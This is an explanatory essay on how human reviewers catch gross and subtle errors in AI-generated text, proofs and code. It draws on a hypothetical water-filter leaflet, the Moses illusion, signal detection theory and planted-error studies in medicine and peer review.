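# Gross and Subtle AI Errors and What Human Reviewers Catch

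## What separates a gross error from a subtle one?

The usual safeguard against AI mistakes is review, in which a person inspects the output before anyone uses it and can correct or reject it. How much review achieves depends on the kind of mistake. A gross error is one that a competent person recognises as wrong as soon as they attend to it, such as a date that does not exist. A subtle error looks right to a competent reader, who can find it only by checking, testing or using special knowledge. A small bug in working code is usually subtle, and so is a real quotation attributed to the wrong speaker.

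Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* expresses the common view that obvious fabrications are easy to catch, while plausible citations and mostly correct summaries go unnoticed. One of its examples is *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, in which The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations. If this view is right, the value of review depends on which kind of error is more common in the output of current systems, and on whether reviewers remove mainly the errors that would have done the least harm.

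### One report with five errors

Suppose a city's water department plans to mail a short report on household filters that remove lead to every home with old pipes, and asks an AI system to write it. The draft reads well but contains five errors.

| Passage in the draft | What is wrong | What a reviewer must do to see it |
|---|---|---|
| The city replaced its first lead pipes on 31 June 2022. | June has 30 days. | Read the sentence |
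| A 2021 survey of home filters supports this choice of model. | The survey does not exist. | Know the field well enough to miss it, or search for it |
| A named trial found that such filters remove 97% of lead. | The figure is real but comes from a different trial. | Open the source |
| Each cartridge lasts for 100 US gallons, or 455 litres. | 100 US gallons is 379 litres. | Recalculate |
| (Nothing about hot water.) | The filter works only with cold water. | Know that a warning belongs there |

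Only the date is plainly a gross error, because a reviewer who knows nothing about water can strike it out. The invented survey is less clear-cut. Someone who has worked on lead filters for years may know every survey on the subject and stop at an unfamiliar one, but anyone else has to look it up. That kind of search won't expose the misattributed figure, because the trial exists, it concerns filters, and the number is correct. The reviewer has to read the trial and notice that the number is not in it.

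The AI system used the imperial gallon, which is 4.546 litres, instead of the US gallon, which is 3.785. A reviewer with a calculator can find this error in ten seconds without consulting a source, provided something prompts them to check.

These four are errors of commission, meaning that the output contains something false or something that should not be there. The missing warning is an omission, something the output should include but does not. It does not make any sentence in the draft wrong, so close reading does not help much, and reviewers need their own idea of what a complete report would include. Similarly, in a Yale School of Medicine study that Axios describes, AI-drafted clinical notes often left out important details such as how long the patient had had symptoms.

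*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) uses Fermat's last theorem to illustrate a subtle error in mathematics. The theorem is that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians exclude zero without stating it, so an AI system that allows zero can "disprove" the theorem with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, would certify the disproof because every step is valid for the statement as entered. Only a reader who knows the unwritten condition would notice that it is missing.

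### How wrong, how visible, how harmful

People tend to conflate how wrong an error is, how visible it is and how much damage it does. Severity is how much harm an error does if nobody corrects it, regardless of how visible it is.

Within one type of mistake, larger errors are often easier to notice, so it is understandable that people confuse the two properties. Most householders would have noticed the error if the draft had put the life of a cartridge at 379,000 litres. At 455 litres, the figure is only a fifth too high and nobody notices. The pattern does not hold across different types of mistake. The citation to the invented survey is entirely false, but it looks exactly like a true one on the page.

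Severity is also separate from whether an error is gross or subtle. The 31st of June harms nobody here. The bad conversion leads a family to run a cartridge 76 litres past its rated capacity, and without the missing warning they could run hot water through the filter and drink the lead. Severity also depends heavily on what people use the text for. The same impossible date in a notice of a legal deadline might cause someone to miss their chance to appeal.

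An error can therefore be well hidden and still be absurd once found. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2006, described such errors in a June 2025 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Terence Tao*. He said mathematicians can quickly spot a bad proof by an untrained person because its basic mistakes are obvious. AI-written proofs can look flawless, and their errors are often subtle, but "when you spot them, they're really stupid", a remark also quoted in The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*. Tao explained that the models had been trained to produce text that looks correct, which is good enough for many purposes.

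Klowden and Tao's example of such a mistake is the assertion that all odd numbers are prime, which is false because nine is three times three. When stated outright, the assertion is a gross error by definition. But a proof can also rely on it without stating it. Suppose the proof introduces an odd number, calls it p, and two pages later assumes that p has no factors other than 1 and itself. Mathematicians usually use the letter p for primes, so a reader may well not notice the mistake, which makes the error subtle even though the mathematics is just as wrong.

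Models have improved a good deal since that interview, and Tao now views them more favorably. In *Terence Tao*, an account of a March 2026 conference talk on OpenAI's own forum, Nicholson (2026) reports that Tao called the models "ready for primetime" in mathematics because they now save more time than they waste. Tao still warned that AI can produce arguments that look polished but hide the weak step.

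The size of an error can have little to do with its consequences. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error, a plus where a minus belongs or the reverse, is among the smallest mistakes in mathematics, but it can invalidate a proof because proofs often depend on two quantities cancelling. The expression x − x is always zero, while x + x is zero only when x is. This error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used.

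Other well-hidden errors have turned out to matter much less. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a checking tool that runs on frontier AI models, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. In another case from the paper, a mathematician, Q. Tang, used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof of a 2022 conjecture, and OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof and three further reviews by AI systems found nothing, but OSVerify then found another error, which broke the proof. Earlier checks had missed the mistakes in both cases, so no one could tell from that alone which ones would be fatal.

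Klowden and Tao grant that one misplaced sign can invalidate a long argument, but they think a local error is more likely to be fixable when the proof follows a clear strategy and resembles arguments that have worked before. That seems right for mathematics, where a conclusion can still be true when a step in its proof is wrong. It is less reassuring for the water report, because a household acts directly on the wrong number.

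### Visible to whom?

Whether an error counts as gross or subtle depends partly on who is reading. The definitions refer to a competent reader, best understood as someone who can do the kind of work in question but isn't a specialist in every point it touches. Some real reviewers are specialists in the relevant point and others are not. A water chemist would see at once that the hot-water warning is missing from the leaflet, but a communications officer at the same department, though competent to edit it, probably would not.

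A reviewer's time matters as much as their knowledge. Papers in some fields of mathematics routinely exceed a hundred pages, and Klowden and Tao report that referees do not always check them line by line, except for the most important results. A referee with a month to spare might redo a calculation that contains a sign error, but with only an afternoon would read just the surrounding prose.

Access to the right document also matters. *Notes* and Retraction Watch deal with real errors, but a reviewer can also raise a false alarm by marking a correct passage as wrong. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recounts how an early check of a proof about repeated quantum games seemed to show that a condition was the wrong way round. The condition concerned the probability of failure, written as the symbol for success with a bar over it, and the software that extracted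 the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was plausible for the extracted formula, and could even support a counterexample to it, but the manuscript contained a different formula.

More often, the reader probably never opens the source. A report in the AI Incident Database describes a test by Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and colleagues. They asked ChatGPT, then running on the older GPT-4o model, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Gu was concerned about people who read the answer and do not click through. To them the citation looks sound, because the paper is real and so is the material from it. Someone who opens the paper and finds a retraction notice sees the problem immediately. The same error is therefore gross or subtle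 depending on whether the reader opens the paper.

### Catch rate

The catch rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds. To find an error, a reviewer has to examine the passage that contains it and then has to recognise it, so for any single error the expected catch rate is a product:

catch rate = probability that the reviewer examines the passage × probability that they recognise the error once they examine it

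To examine a passage is to read it while asking whether it is true. The second probability covers any check the reviewer then makes. For the misattributed figure, it includes the chance that the reviewer opens the trial. For an omission, the "passage" is the place where the missing material should be.

By definition, nearly every reviewer who examines a gross error notices it, but its catch rate can still be low. As a made-up example, if the date "31 June" is in an appendix that one reviewer in five examines, and 95% of those reviewers notice the problem, the catch rate is 0.2 × 0.95, or 19%. If the bad conversion is in the main instructions, which 90% of reviewers examine, and 40% of those catch it by redoing the sum, the catch rate is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. Reviewers can therefore catch a subtle error more often than a gross one if more of them examine the part of the document that contains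 it.

Multiplying the average chances of examination and recognition overstates how often reviewers catch these two errors. The averages are 55% and 67.5%, which multiply to about 37%, but the true average catch rate is 27.5%. The product is too high because the error that is easier to recognise is in the passage that fewer people examine. The correct average comes from multiplying the two chances for each error and then averaging the results.

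A catch rate is hard to measure because it requires knowing how many errors there were. OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts within a day, or 0.4%, but that figure is neither an error rate nor a catch rate, and nobody can calculate either from it without knowing what is wrong in the other 719. Researchers get around this problem by planting errors, so that they know the true number.

Polished writing can lower the first probability as well as the second. Mathematicians have long relied on what Klowden and Tao call smell, an impression of whether an argument is sound that forms well before anyone checks its steps, and clumsy writing contributed to that impression. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Tao says that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible writer too and would stress the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal." Referees now have less evidence for deciding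 which papers to suspect.

Within a single proof, human authors leave traces of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma (a small result proved on the way to a larger one). Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, calls this natural friction and argues that it shows readers where to slow down. An over-polished AI proof makes the routine and difficult steps look equally easy, so a reader with time to examine only a tenth of it closely loses the best guide to which parts to examine.

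## Why does a careful reader pass over a plausible error?

A reviewer can ask whether a passage is true and still miss an error in it. Psychologists have studied this for more than forty years, largely with variations on one trick question: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People usually answer "two", and they often miss the mistake even though they know that Noah built the ark in the Bible.

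### The Moses illusion

The psychologists Erickson and Mattson published the first experiments in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be faulty and impossible to answer, then included four that contained a wrong term. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants answered 52.3% of these as if nothing were wrong, though they knew enough to object. When participants instead judged whether statements were true or false, with Moses at the start of the sentence, they still accepted 26.5% of the faulty statements.

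A third experiment varied the name that replaced Noah's. Many people accepted another biblical figure, but the illusion disappeared when the name was Nixon. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulates twenty years of such studies and puts the illusion rate for the standard wrong names in this experiment at 35.8%. Speckmann and Unkelbach repeat the first experiment's figure of 52.3%, which may be a slip.

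Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people notice the wrong name but, out of politeness, answer the question they think the experimenter meant. They included "can't say", or a more explicit version of it, as an option on every question. Across four experiments with 914 people, participants still accepted between 39% and 53% of the faulty questions. Ignorance explains little of this. In one experiment, the researchers tested everyone's knowledge afterwards, and the rate fell only from 54% to 52% when they dropped the questions people could not have got right.

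Lack of effort doesn't explain much either. In two of the experiments, some participants won or lost 30 cents on each answer, with up to €12 at stake. They accepted 7.8 of the 20 faulty questions on average, against 8.9 for the other participants. This small improvement came mostly from caution. Participants with money at stake chose "don't know" more often, but their number of correct answers did not reliably change.

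People who miss the wrong name in a question don't seem to be skipping over it. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes earlier work by Reder and Kusbit that timed people as they read the questions one word at a time. If anything, people spent longer on the wrong name when they missed the error than when they caught it. Reder and Kusbit also found that people who studied the correct facts shortly beforehand answered faster but were no better at catching the errors.

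The explanation that survived these tests is partial matching. A reader compares a sentence with what they remember and accepts it if the overlap is good enough. Memory would be nearly useless if it required an exact match, because people seldom ask about a fact in the words in which someone else learned it. Moses overlaps with Noah much more than Nixon does, because Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures to whom God gave commands involving water. *The Moses illusion* sets out a version of partial matching in which readers detect errors in two passes. The first flags a possible mismatch and the second inspects it closely. If that is right, a careful reader may never inspect the wrong word closely, because the first pass did not flag it.

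Readers can miss a wrong word even when it is not very close to the right one. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, gave some people close substitutes such as Moses and others more distant ones such as Goliath. With a five-second limit and a pattern of crosses to memorise, participants caught 13.5% of the close substitutes and 28.9% of the distant ones. With unlimited time and instructions to think as deeply as possible, they caught 30.1% and 47.2%, but still missed most of the errors.

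Whether people notice an error depends on the scenario as well as the wording. Büttner's table includes experiments by Barton and Sanford, who asked people where to bury the survivors of an accident. In one, 60% noticed the problem when the question said "survivors", but only 17.5% did when it said "injured" or "wounded", which imply that someone is alive without saying so. Only 23% objected to burying the "surviving dead". In another experiment, between 26% and 46% noticed the problem when the accident was a plane crash, and between 73% and 93% when it was a bicycle crash. People expect burials after a plane crash, so the question sounds normal. These mistakes are ridiculous once someone points them out, rather like the ones Tao describes in AI-written proofs.

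### Wrong words that are real words

Ordinary proofreading has the same pattern. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 48 people passages of about 350 words, each with eight errors of spelling, eight of grammar and eight of meaning. The misspellings produced non-words, such as "graeter". The errors of meaning were correctly spelled words in the wrong place, such as "moon" for "sun", or "smokers" swapped with "nonsmokers". Participants had seven minutes per passage, ample time to read it.

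Shafto's readers found and corrected 76% of the misspellings, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the errors of meaning. A reader can tell that "graeter" is wrong from the word alone, but to see that "nonsmokers" is wrong, the reader has to work out what the sentence claims and compare it with something else. Shafto counted only errors that readers also corrected, so the share they noticed may have been somewhat higher. But finding the errors was a large part of the difficulty, since overall accuracy rose from 59% to 83% when bold italics marked them.

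Current AI systems rarely misspell words, so the errors in their drafts tend to resemble those in Shafto's third group. For example, the water report's cartridge life of 455 litres is correctly written and appears in a grammatical sentence.

Readers also miss mistakes that break the rules of grammar. *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions* (Huang and Staub, 2021) reviews experiments on swapped, missing and repeated words. In one study, people judged whether five-word sentences were grammatical. They misjudged 12% to 16% of sentences like "The white was cat big", compared with about 3% of correct sentences. Daydreaming may explain some missed errors, but people miss them even when they see one sentence at a time and have been asked to look for mistakes.

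One theory in the review treats reading as inference about what the writer meant:

P(intended message | words seen) ∝ P(intended message) × P(words seen | intended message)

A reader will mentally replace the printed words with a different message when that message is likely in itself and a small slip could have turned it into what is on the page. For example, many readers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" supply the missing "to" and understand that the daughter received a candle. The correction can happen so fast that the reader never becomes aware of it. In Huang and Staub's experiments, the eye movements of readers who missed an error generally showed no sign that they had registered it.

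If this theory is right, knowledge can make a reviewer miss an error. Someone who knows which way round the smokers and nonsmokers should go can easily read the sentence as if it were correct. A member of the public who reads it later lacks that knowledge and will believe what is printed.

### Does easy reading make people less critical?

Processing fluency is how easily someone takes in a piece of text, and one long-standing idea is that people treat this ease as a sign of truth. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite a 2008 study by Song and Schwarz in which people fell for the Moses illusion less often when the question was harder to process. They suggest that the difficulty prompts people to think more critically.

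This would be a problem for reviewing AI text, which is nearly always easy to read, whether or not it is accurate. But the evidence is fairly thin. It comes from trivia questions, and the same line of research includes a finding that a fishy smell reduces the illusion, so it would be wise to wait for more replications before printing drafts in a hard-to-read font. Difficult content is also different from difficult presentation. It may make readers more suspicious, but it also uses up the attention they need for checking. Shafto's participants did no better overall on passages from advanced psychology texts than on simple stories, and the harder passages put older participants at a particular disadvantage.

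### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A reviewer who starts catching more errors may have become better at seeing them or just more willing to object. Signal detection theory distinguishes between the two.

Suppose that every passage the reviewer examines arouses some degree of suspicion, which varies from passage to passage because even correct text sometimes looks odd. For correct text, suspicion follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For errors, the curve has the same shape but a higher mean. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two means. The threshold, c, is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer objects. Then:

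catch rate = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The first formula applies only to passages the reviewer examines, so it gives the second of the two probabilities that make up the overall catch rate.

Suppose gross errors have a mean of 3, subtle errors have a mean of 1, and the reviewer's threshold is 1.5. The reviewer catches 93% of the gross errors (1 − Φ(−1.5)) and 31% of the subtle ones (1 − Φ(0.5)), and objects to 7% of the correct passages. A more suspicious reviewer might have a threshold of 0.5.

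| | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross errors caught | 93% | 99% |
| Subtle errors caught | 31% | 69% |
| Correct passages wrongly marked | 7% | 31% |

The lower threshold more than doubles the catch rate for subtle errors, but it also raises many more false alarms. In a draft with 190 correct passages and 10 subtle errors, the reviewer would find about seven errors instead of three and raise about 59 false alarms instead of 13. Greater sensitivity would be far better. If subtle errors had a mean of 2 instead of 1, a reviewer with the original threshold of 1.5 would also catch 69% of them, and the false alarm rate would stay at 7%.

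Kamas and colleagues applied this theory to the Moses illusion and found that most of the apparent improvements were changes in the threshold. In one experiment, participants who only had to say whether each question was faulty caught 62% of the faulty questions, compared with 40% for those who also had to answer the questions. But the first group also objected to 11% of the sound questions, compared with 5%, and their sensitivity was not reliably higher.

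The researchers then printed the critical word in capitals, so that people read "How many animals of each kind did MOSES take on the ark?" They expected nobody to have trouble with this. In the first version of the experiment, the share of faulty questions that people caught rose from 48% to 62%, while false alarms rose from 4% to 9%. By the formulas above, those averages give a threshold that falls from about 1.75 to 1.34 and a sensitivity that stays close to 1.7. The researchers calculated their own measure for each person separately and found a small gain in sensitivity alongside the change in threshold. Across this experiment and a repeat, people still answered 25% of the faulty questions as if they were sound when the wrong word was in capitals, compared with 34% when it was not.

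A lower threshold may still be worthwhile, because a reviewer who objects can go on to check, whereas an objection in these experiments was a final answer. Fifty-nine unnecessary checks would take ten minutes at ten seconds each, which is about the time needed to redo the litre conversion. But few reviewers would finish them if each check meant reading a clinical trial.

### Why omissions are harder still

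Unlike the errors discussed so far, the missing hot-water warning leaves nothing on the page that a reader could find suspicious. In partial matching, readers compare the words in front of them with what they remember, and every sentence in the instructions matches well.

A missing "to" is a mild version of the problem because grammar requires something in that position, but many readers still fail to notice. Huang and Staub also describe experiments by Gibson and colleagues in which readers mentally inserted a missing "to" much more readily than they ignored an extra one. People are used to writers leaving things out and fill the gaps themselves. No rule of grammar requires a safety warning, so a reader has even less reason to notice when one is missing.

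In signal detection theory, a reviewer who does not expect a warning has a sensitivity (d′) of 0, because incomplete instructions look exactly like complete ones and arouse the same suspicion on average. The two formulas then become identical. With a threshold of 1.5, this reviewer would object to 7% of both incomplete and complete passages. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would raise both rates to 31%, so greater suspicion does not help the reviewer tell them apart. The objections would concern the missing warning only by luck. The water chemist expects the warning and therefore has a sensitivity well above zero.

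### Do experts do better in their own field?

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers answering trivia questions, so the results may not fully apply to professionals. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested graduate students in biology and history on questions from both fields. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were actually searching for gold. The students missed fewer errors in their own field but still missed some, even when bold type and underlining drew attention to the wrong words. Cantor and Marsh explain this by saying that experts also use shortcuts to judge truth, since the shortcuts usually give the right answer.

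That makes it hard to believe that expertise abolishes the effect. The size of the effect at work is still uncertain, because the participants were graduate students taking a quiz, not professionals reviewing a piece of work. Professionals can open a source, redo a calculation or ask a colleague, which should help them catch more errors. But half the questions in most of these experiments were faulty, a far higher share than a reviewer would normally meet, and rarer errors may be easier to miss. The experimenters also chose facts that most participants already knew. Hardly anyone remembers which of several trials found that a filter removed 97% of lead, so even an expert may have nothing in memory that conflicts with the misattributed figure in the water report. The laboratory percentages are therefore a poor guide to catch rates in professional work, though the mechanism probably carries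 over.

Beucler and colleagues found that, under time pressure, people were about 74% confident in their answers when they missed a close substitute, compared with 89% when they correctly answered a sound question. They had apparently registered some of the mismatch. Participants could do little with that slight doubt, but a reviewer could treat it as a reason to open the source. However, there were signs that the doubt was weakest for the errors that were hardest to spot, although that result did not hold up in every analysis.

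## How many errors do reviewers catch when the true number is known?

In the trivia experiments, the researchers knew which questions were faulty because they had written them. Someone who reviews AI drafts at work doesn't know which parts are wrong. Suppose the report on lead filters contains five errors and an editor at the water department corrects two. The catch rate is 40%, but the editor can't calculate it without knowing about the other three errors, and would be just as satisfied if the draft had contained only two.

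### How planting works and how it can mislead

In a planted-error study, researchers insert a fixed number of errors into documents they have already checked. They mix these with clean documents to measure false alarms too, and ask reviewers to mark whatever is wrong.

Planting can also help to estimate how many errors were there to begin with, a technique that software engineers call error seeding. If reviewers find the same share of natural errors as of planted ones, then:

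natural errors present ≈ natural errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

Suppose a reviewer finds 18 of 20 planted errors, plus 4 that the AI system made. If the reviewer catches both kinds at the same 90% rate, the AI system made about 4 ÷ 0.9 errors, or between four and five, and almost none are left in the draft. But if the planted errors were gross and the AI system's own errors are subtle, with a catch rate of 20%, the system made about 20 errors and about 16 are still in the draft.

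Realistic omissions are particularly hard to plant. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differ by a single error to test AI checkers. They found that 32% of the facts they mapped in real notes appeared in more than one place, as did about half of the critical ones. When they tried to delete every trace of a fact, a panel of AI models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. The panel rejected most of the others because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. A study that uses only complete deletions therefore tests a rather unusual kind of omission.

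Reviewers in these studies also tend to know they are looking for mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* had people classify samples with advice from an AI system that made errors. Of the participants the researchers had warned about the risk of errors, 93% later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of the others. These are self-reports, not catch rates, but they suggest that a laboratory reviewer starts out more suspicious than someone at work.

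Test material can also contain an unrealistically high number of errors, as it did in the trivia experiments. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested radiologists on 100 reports that contained 64 planted errors. The researchers also ran an AI checker over 800 real reports, and two senior radiologists reviewed what it flagged and confirmed 117 errors, or about 15 per 100 reports. The checker must have missed some, but real errors were probably still much rarer than the planted ones. The warning and the high number of errors probably both raise catch rates, so I expect most of the figures below to be higher than what reviewers achieve in ordinary work.

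Natural errors avoid these problems, but the answer key has to be correct. Researchers often judge AI-written notes against notes by clinicians. Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. The notes came from two collections, which averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note. Some of these may be false alarms by the AI models, but a key with even half as many errors would be a poor standard. Fox and colleagues also cite a comparison in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. A reviewer's measured catch rate would depend heavily on which of these two sets of findings was used as the key.

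### Errors visible on the page

Some errors contradict another part of the same document, so a reviewer can find them without opening a source. Many of the errors Shen and colleagues planted were of this kind. A radiology report has a findings section, which describes the scan, and an impression, which gives the conclusion. If the findings describe a fracture in the left hand and the impression puts it in the right, one of them is wrong.

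Human doctors had written these reports, in Chinese. Twelve radiologists read all 100: four seniors, four attendings (qualified specialists) and four residents (doctors still in training). Averaged over the twelve, the catch rates were:

| Planted error | Number planted | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left for right, or a similar confusion | 18 | 73% |
| Wrong Chinese character | 14 | 65% |
| Wrong word or phrase put in | 8 | 63% |
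| Word or phrase left out | 12 | 62% |
| Wrong date, unit, numbering or punctuation | 12 | 55% |

The radiologists found about 65% of the errors overall, and each raised false alarms in only 2% to 8% of the reports. The spelling result is lower than the 76% for Shafto's readers, but those readers were looking for non-words such as "graeter". Most Chinese typing software converts sounds into characters, so a slip tends to produce a real character with the same sound, which is closer to typing "moon" for "sun".

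Experience mattered more than the type of error. Seniors found 81% of the errors, attendings 68% and residents 45%. The differences between error types in the table are less certain because each type had few examples. A resident who finds 5 of 12 omissions could have a true catch rate between about 19% and 68%.

Shen and colleagues also tested natural errors. They mixed 50 sound reports with 50 that had failed quality control at two other hospitals and contained 60 errors in total. One resident found 62% of these errors and one attending found 72%, so the planted errors don't seem to have been unrealistically easy to find. However, quality control had already caught all 60, so the sample favours errors that people can see.

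Detection rates vary widely in other radiology experiments. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that Gertz and colleagues planted similar errors in 200 reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attendings and residents caught 80.0%. Shen and colleagues cite another study in which human readers caught between 33% and 69% of factual errors in head scan reports. A particular department's detection rate would be hard to predict from these results.

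The largest experiment made the error almost impossible to miss. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect. The exercise came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four of the answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the rest, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and the other half that an AI grader had. Each teacher then gave a mark of their own, and the researchers calculated:

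grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0. When the suggestion was too harsh, the average gap was 1.39 under the colleague's label and 1.59 under the AI label, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. The headline figure of 22% comes from a regression, which estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no statistically reliable difference.

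This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, but it appeared in only one direction. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to how teachers saw the AI grader's ability and responsibility. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says of the AI grader, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." That may be right, but I am less sure of the explanation than of the effect, because teachers on average rated the AI grader less favourably than the colleague in both scenarios. Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology were the most likely to leave a harsh AI mark in place.

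I find it more striking that so much of the error remained under either label. Teachers only had to count four correct answers, yet the average gap was about half of the 3 points it would have been if nobody had changed the mark. Many may have noticed the error but settled on a mark between 5 and 8. The experiment therefore measures how far people correct an error, which can be much less than how often they notice it. It cannot measure false alarms, because every teacher saw a wrong mark.

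### Errors visible only beside the source

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, asked six emergency physicians to edit AI-drafted discharge notes for 50 past cases at a hospital in Seoul. The researchers then audited the drafts and found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians had removed it, and the least experienced had left it in.

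That is a catch rate of 83% for a single error. If the six were a random sample of physicians, the true rate for this error could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and other inventions may be much harder to spot. The physicians also had the advantage of having already worked through the patient's record. They had written their own notes on the same 50 cases in an earlier session, followed by an hour's break.

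The audit also found six omissions. Song and colleagues checked the notes that the physicians had written by hand for the same cases and found the same item missing from 21 of the 36. They took this as a sign that the missing items were minor. They may be right, although physicians can also forget things that matter. The comparison does not give a catch rate, because it does not show whether anyone who edited an AI draft put the missing item back. The most informative cases would be the 15 in which the physician had written the item down an hour earlier. Editing may not have restored much, since three other physicians, who did not know which version was which, rated the edited notes slightly less complete than the untouched drafts, at 4.23 against 4.34 out of 5.

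Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how many omissions clinicians find in AI-written summaries. They gave three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, the summaries and source documents and asked them to highlight important content that was missing. GPT-5 produced the answer key, and two clinicians had checked its judgements on a sample of documents. In the 38 reviews done without automated warnings, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions on average and took about 11 minutes per review. Their individual rates varied widely, at 70%, 63% and 20%.

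Even the 50.4% result partly reflects how much the clinicians highlighted. They marked about 33 sentences per review, and only 15% of the highlights matched an omission in the key. The source documents in the two collections average 52 and 115 sentences, so I roughly estimate that a person who highlighted 33 sentences at random would have found about a third of the omissions. Part of the problem is that people disagree about what a summary should include. The two clinicians who checked the key did not fully agree either, especially on notes of short consultations.

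The clinicians in this study also removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that the source did not support. This probably overstates how many they recognised as false, because one clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which can remove a false sentence without anyone noticing the error.

Fox and colleagues cite two further results on clinical text. In a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of objective errors. In MEDEC, a collection of notes with and without false statements, two physicians judged whether each note contained an error and were right 81% and 69% of the time. Those two figures include correct judgments of clean notes, so they are not catch rates. If half the notes were clean, a physician who never flagged an error would be right 50% of the time.

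None of these studies found that people were clearly worse at catching omissions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, suggests that they may be. I think that holds only when the reviewer has nothing to compare the draft with. Shen's radiologists could compare the impression with the findings. Bedi's clinicians had the source open and had specific instructions to look for missing content. A person editing the water report has no document containing the hot-water warning, unless they think to look up the manufacturer's instructions.

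*For the record* also reports the most favourable result for human review, which cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review may have done so much better there than with fluent AI summaries because a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense.

### Errors that take working out

A programmer may have all the relevant text on the screen and still have to reason about what the code will do. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written postconditions, which are statements of what must be true when a function finishes. In an invented example, a function removes duplicates from a list. "The result contains no repeated items" is a correct postcondition. "The result is shorter than the input" sounds just as reasonable, but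 it is false whenever the original list had no duplicates.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but did much worse on the incorrect ones. Some of this could be a habit of approving, since a programmer who approved 74% of assertions at random would be right about 74% of the correct ones and only 26% of the incorrect ones. A related study, in which ten developers thought aloud as they worked, suggests a second cause. The developers often compared each clause of the assertion directly with the function's documentation, which is a form of partial matching. The clause "shorter than the input" fits a description of a function that removes things, but trying the function on the list 1, 2, 3 would show that the output is not always shorter.

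Programmers had similar trouble with early versions of ChatGPT. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir and colleagues analysed ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and showed some of them to twelve people. They overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. They still preferred ChatGPT's answers to the human ones 35% of the time, partly because the answers were thorough and well phrased. The model is long out of date, but the findings about readers presumably still apply.

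Reviewers of human work also miss many errors. Medical journals have planted errors in manuscripts since the 1990s to test their peer reviewers. Godlee and colleagues (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *BMJ*, who mentioned two on average. Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, tested 607 *BMJ* reviewers with three papers, each containing nine major errors. Reviewers reported an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the total, and training made little difference.

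Some of the errors that reviewers missed were fairly plain. Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent a fictitious manuscript to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal, and 68% of the 203 who replied did not notice that its results didn't support its conclusions.

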